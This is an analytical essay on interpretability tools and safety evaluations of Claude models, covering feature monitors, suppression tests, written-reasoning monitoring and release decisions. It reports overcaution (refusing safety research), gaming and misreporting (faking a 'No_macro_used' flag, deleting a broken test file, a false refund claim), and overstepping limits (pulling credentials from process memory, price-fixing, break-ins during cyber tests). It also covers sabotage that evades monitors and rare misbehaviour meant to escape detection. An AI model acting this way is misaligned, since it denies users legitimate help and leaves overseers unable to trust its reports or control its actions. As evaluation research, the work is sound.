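In another session, the model lacked the credentials it needed to sign a code change and tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. When steered against this feature, the model did the task by ordinary means. Steering moderately towards it also reduced the search for credentials, but because the model refused to continue. The feature therefore seems to represent both the risky action and the idea that it is bad, so more activity does not always mean more danger.

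These cases are persuasive as explanations, but they provide little evidence of how reliable the tools are. Anthropic chose which episodes to publish, and a label such as "strategic manipulation" or "guilt and shame" summarises the texts on which a feature is active without establishing that the model had the corresponding intention or feeling.

Checking many features also produces false alarms. To find episodes in training, Anthropic flagged any transcript on which a chosen feature exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. A harmless transcript has a 1% chance of being flagged by one feature, but a 39% chance of being flagged by at least one of 50 independent features. Anthropic therefore used a Claude model to sort the flagged transcripts into groups and discard the uninteresting ones. Staff then read the most concerning groups.

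Anthropic says it never used the feature activations directly as a training signal. This seems wise, because training a model to keep a feature inactive might teach it to represent the same plan in another way, and the monitor would stop working.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

After an incident, a developer also needs to know what in training caused the behaviour. Training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI compared autoencoder features before and after such training and found several that represent badly behaved characters, or personas. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, and its activity helped predict which models would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely repaired the model.

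The researchers had caused that fault themselves, so they could cleanly compare the model with and without it. Ordinary training changes many things at once. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic took transcripts of misbehaviour, cut them off just before the harmful action, and had both the final model and its pretrained version continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and acted without permission more often. It deceived and took destructive actions slightly less often, so post-training hadn't created those tendencies.

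Anthropic then tried to trace the changes to internal features and mostly failed. The effect of steering along a feature often changed during training, and the features that became more active weren't consistently the ones that influenced the behaviour. Searching the training data for commands and phrases from the incidents sometimes worked better, because it found examples that rewarded very similar actions.

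A better-understood case came from Opus 4.6, which repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. An attribution graph traced the error to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, which suggested that the model had memorised the answer. Checking the training data confirmed the cause. The data had 48 as the answer, so the model had received a higher reward for writing it.

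Internal tools can also help explain why a model takes a destructive action. In Mythos Preview, steering with vectors for calm emotions made the model think less before acting and cause more damage. Vectors for frustration or for a careful character had the opposite effect. Calm emotions were also more active just before destructive actions when the model wasn't steered. A simple remedy may be to have the model stop and reason before it deletes anything.

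In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported more serious incidents, in which Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after those disclosures. Earlier suppression tests had found only modest increases in misbehaviour, but they hadn't covered the situation in which the break-ins occurred.

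### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest way to look for hidden aims, but it is becoming less reliable. SHADE-Arena, a set of tests for covert sabotage, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful one that it must complete without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the harmful task in its reasoning 74% of the time, while Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Opus 4.6 completed the sabotage undetected in 18% of attempts when the monitor could see its reasoning, significantly more often than earlier models.

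For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a stronger monitor that reasons before it gives a score. Undetected sabotage fell to 0–3% for Opus 4.6 and was 4–5% for Mythos Preview, so a better monitor can make up for some of the loss. When given more room to think, Opus 4.6 mentioned the harmful task almost every time it attempted it, but Mythos Preview's reasoning stayed on the main task.

The model's reasoning doesn't seem to contain a secret code. Anthropic trained two copies of Opus 4.6's base model on 11,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning, one on the original text and the other on paraphrases that should have destroyed any code hidden in the wording. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition. It is more likely that the model leaves things out of its reasoning, which paraphrasing can't detect.

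Mythos Preview also left out its reasoning about graders. Anthropic asked it to complete a task without macros, a kind of small program. It used macros anyway and added an unused line that set `No_macro_used` to true. The verbalizer described this as a trick to fool an automatic check, but the model never mentioned a grader. In a second episode, the model was told not to modify test files but deleted one that its changes had broken. The descriptions for about 10% of its tokens referred to grading. No matching autoencoder feature was active, which Anthropic attributes to the autoencoder's limits. Anthropic didn't test whether the unstated reasoning about grading influenced the model's actions.

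Anthropic later measured the gap in Opus 4.8. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's reasoning included open speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. The verbalizer's descriptions indicated thoughts about grading in about 5% of sampled episodes, but most of these were harmless, since a model can notice that a grader exists without trying to exploit it. The descriptions indicated an attempt to exploit the grader in 0.5% of sampled episodes, which is the closer comparison to the 0.1%. On these figures, an overseer who read only the reasoning would miss about four in five cases. The two percentages come from different samples and methods, so the true share could be quite different.

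Opus 4.8 is also bad at following instructions about what to include in its reasoning. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model couldn't easily hide its reasoning on purpose. That is a fair argument, but the model can also leave out reasoning unintentionally.

### Developers checking their own models

Critics question whether these tests have construct validity, meaning that they measure what their names imply. For example, a model that mentions being tested less often after the push may no longer suspect a test, or it may only be less likely to say so. The Opus 4.6 results suggest a mixture of the two.

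Another complaint is that related models do most of the checking. A version of Opus 4.5 without safety training ran and scored about 2,400 audit conversations with Opus 4.6. A copy of Opus 4.6 described its activations, and Sonnet 4.5 judged those descriptions. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* (2026) objects that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little human supervision. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* (2026) calls Anthropic the most transparent of the leading developers, but points out that Opus 4.6 helped debug its own evaluations.

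Using related models doesn't make the results wrong, but agreement between them is weaker evidence, because they may share the same blind spots.

Outside testers have found important problems in Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute reported that the models refused reasonable requests to help with safety research. Anthropic reproduced the problem, and refusals on its test fell from around 60% for the earlier models to 14% for Opus 4.6. Internal features suggested the model had been classifying these requests as harmful or manipulative. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending business with instructions to maximise profit. The model tried to fix prices with competitors, and told a customer it would refund $3.50 but didn't send the money.

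Outsiders often get little time, however. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, they had only days. On thezvi, Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one released. Mowshowitz infers from METR's report that it could run few tests and had to rely on something close to anecdotes. Outside evaluators would need access to activations as well as conversations to repeat the suppression tests.

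Mowshowitz also criticises how Anthropic justifies its releases. Anthropic describes each model's alignment risk as a change from the previous model, and he fears that this could let it keep using an argument that is no longer credible. The suppression results are open to the same criticism. Mythos Preview's result looks reassuring partly because even the suppressed model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6, but that comparison is reassuring only if Opus 4.6 was an acceptable standard. Small increases from one model to the next can also compound, and five successive increases of 10% make a total increase of 61%.

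Mowshowitz's main objection to the Mythos 5.2 decision concerns AI research, where Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. METR had recently estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, yet Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5.2 didn't meet the threshold. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz is right that an estimate just below a limit can't rule out a value above it, and the same applies to a suppression test with wide error bars.

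### What a release decision can claim

A suppression test is most informative when it finds something. One clear case of a new and severe behaviour, such as sabotage that appears only when the model's test awareness is suppressed, would justify delaying a release, even if nobody could estimate how often it happens. A modest increase in help with misuse would call for other measures, such as stronger filters on dangerous requests, because the model's refusals may be weaker in practice than they look.

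A test that finds no severe cases only puts an upper limit on how often they occur. If 2,400 conversations contain none, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 0.125%, or 1,250 in a million similar conversations. Auditors deliberately provoke the model, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But the test may have missed situations that occur only in deployment, as the cyber incidents showed.

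A model could also try to escape detection by misbehaving very rarely. Anthropic tested this by asking Mythos Preview to take a harmless action 1% of the time. In 4,000 attempts, the model should have acted about 40 times, but it never did. When Anthropic suggested a way to generate random numbers, the model acted 18 times. This is good evidence that the model can't yet act at such a low rate without help. But a model that misbehaves only when it recognises a sign of real use wouldn't need that ability.

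A developer can therefore reasonably say that, in the model version and scenarios tested, suppressing certain directions changed misbehaviour more than the control vectors did. The statement should name the version, list the scenarios, and give the suppression strength and the size of the difference from the controls. It should also report how much latent awareness remained, who scored the transcripts and whether outsiders could repeat the experiment. If the released version differs from the tested one, the developer should repeat at least the most informative tests before release. These results do not support a claim that the model has no hidden aims, or that it would behave the same way if it were certain nobody was watching.
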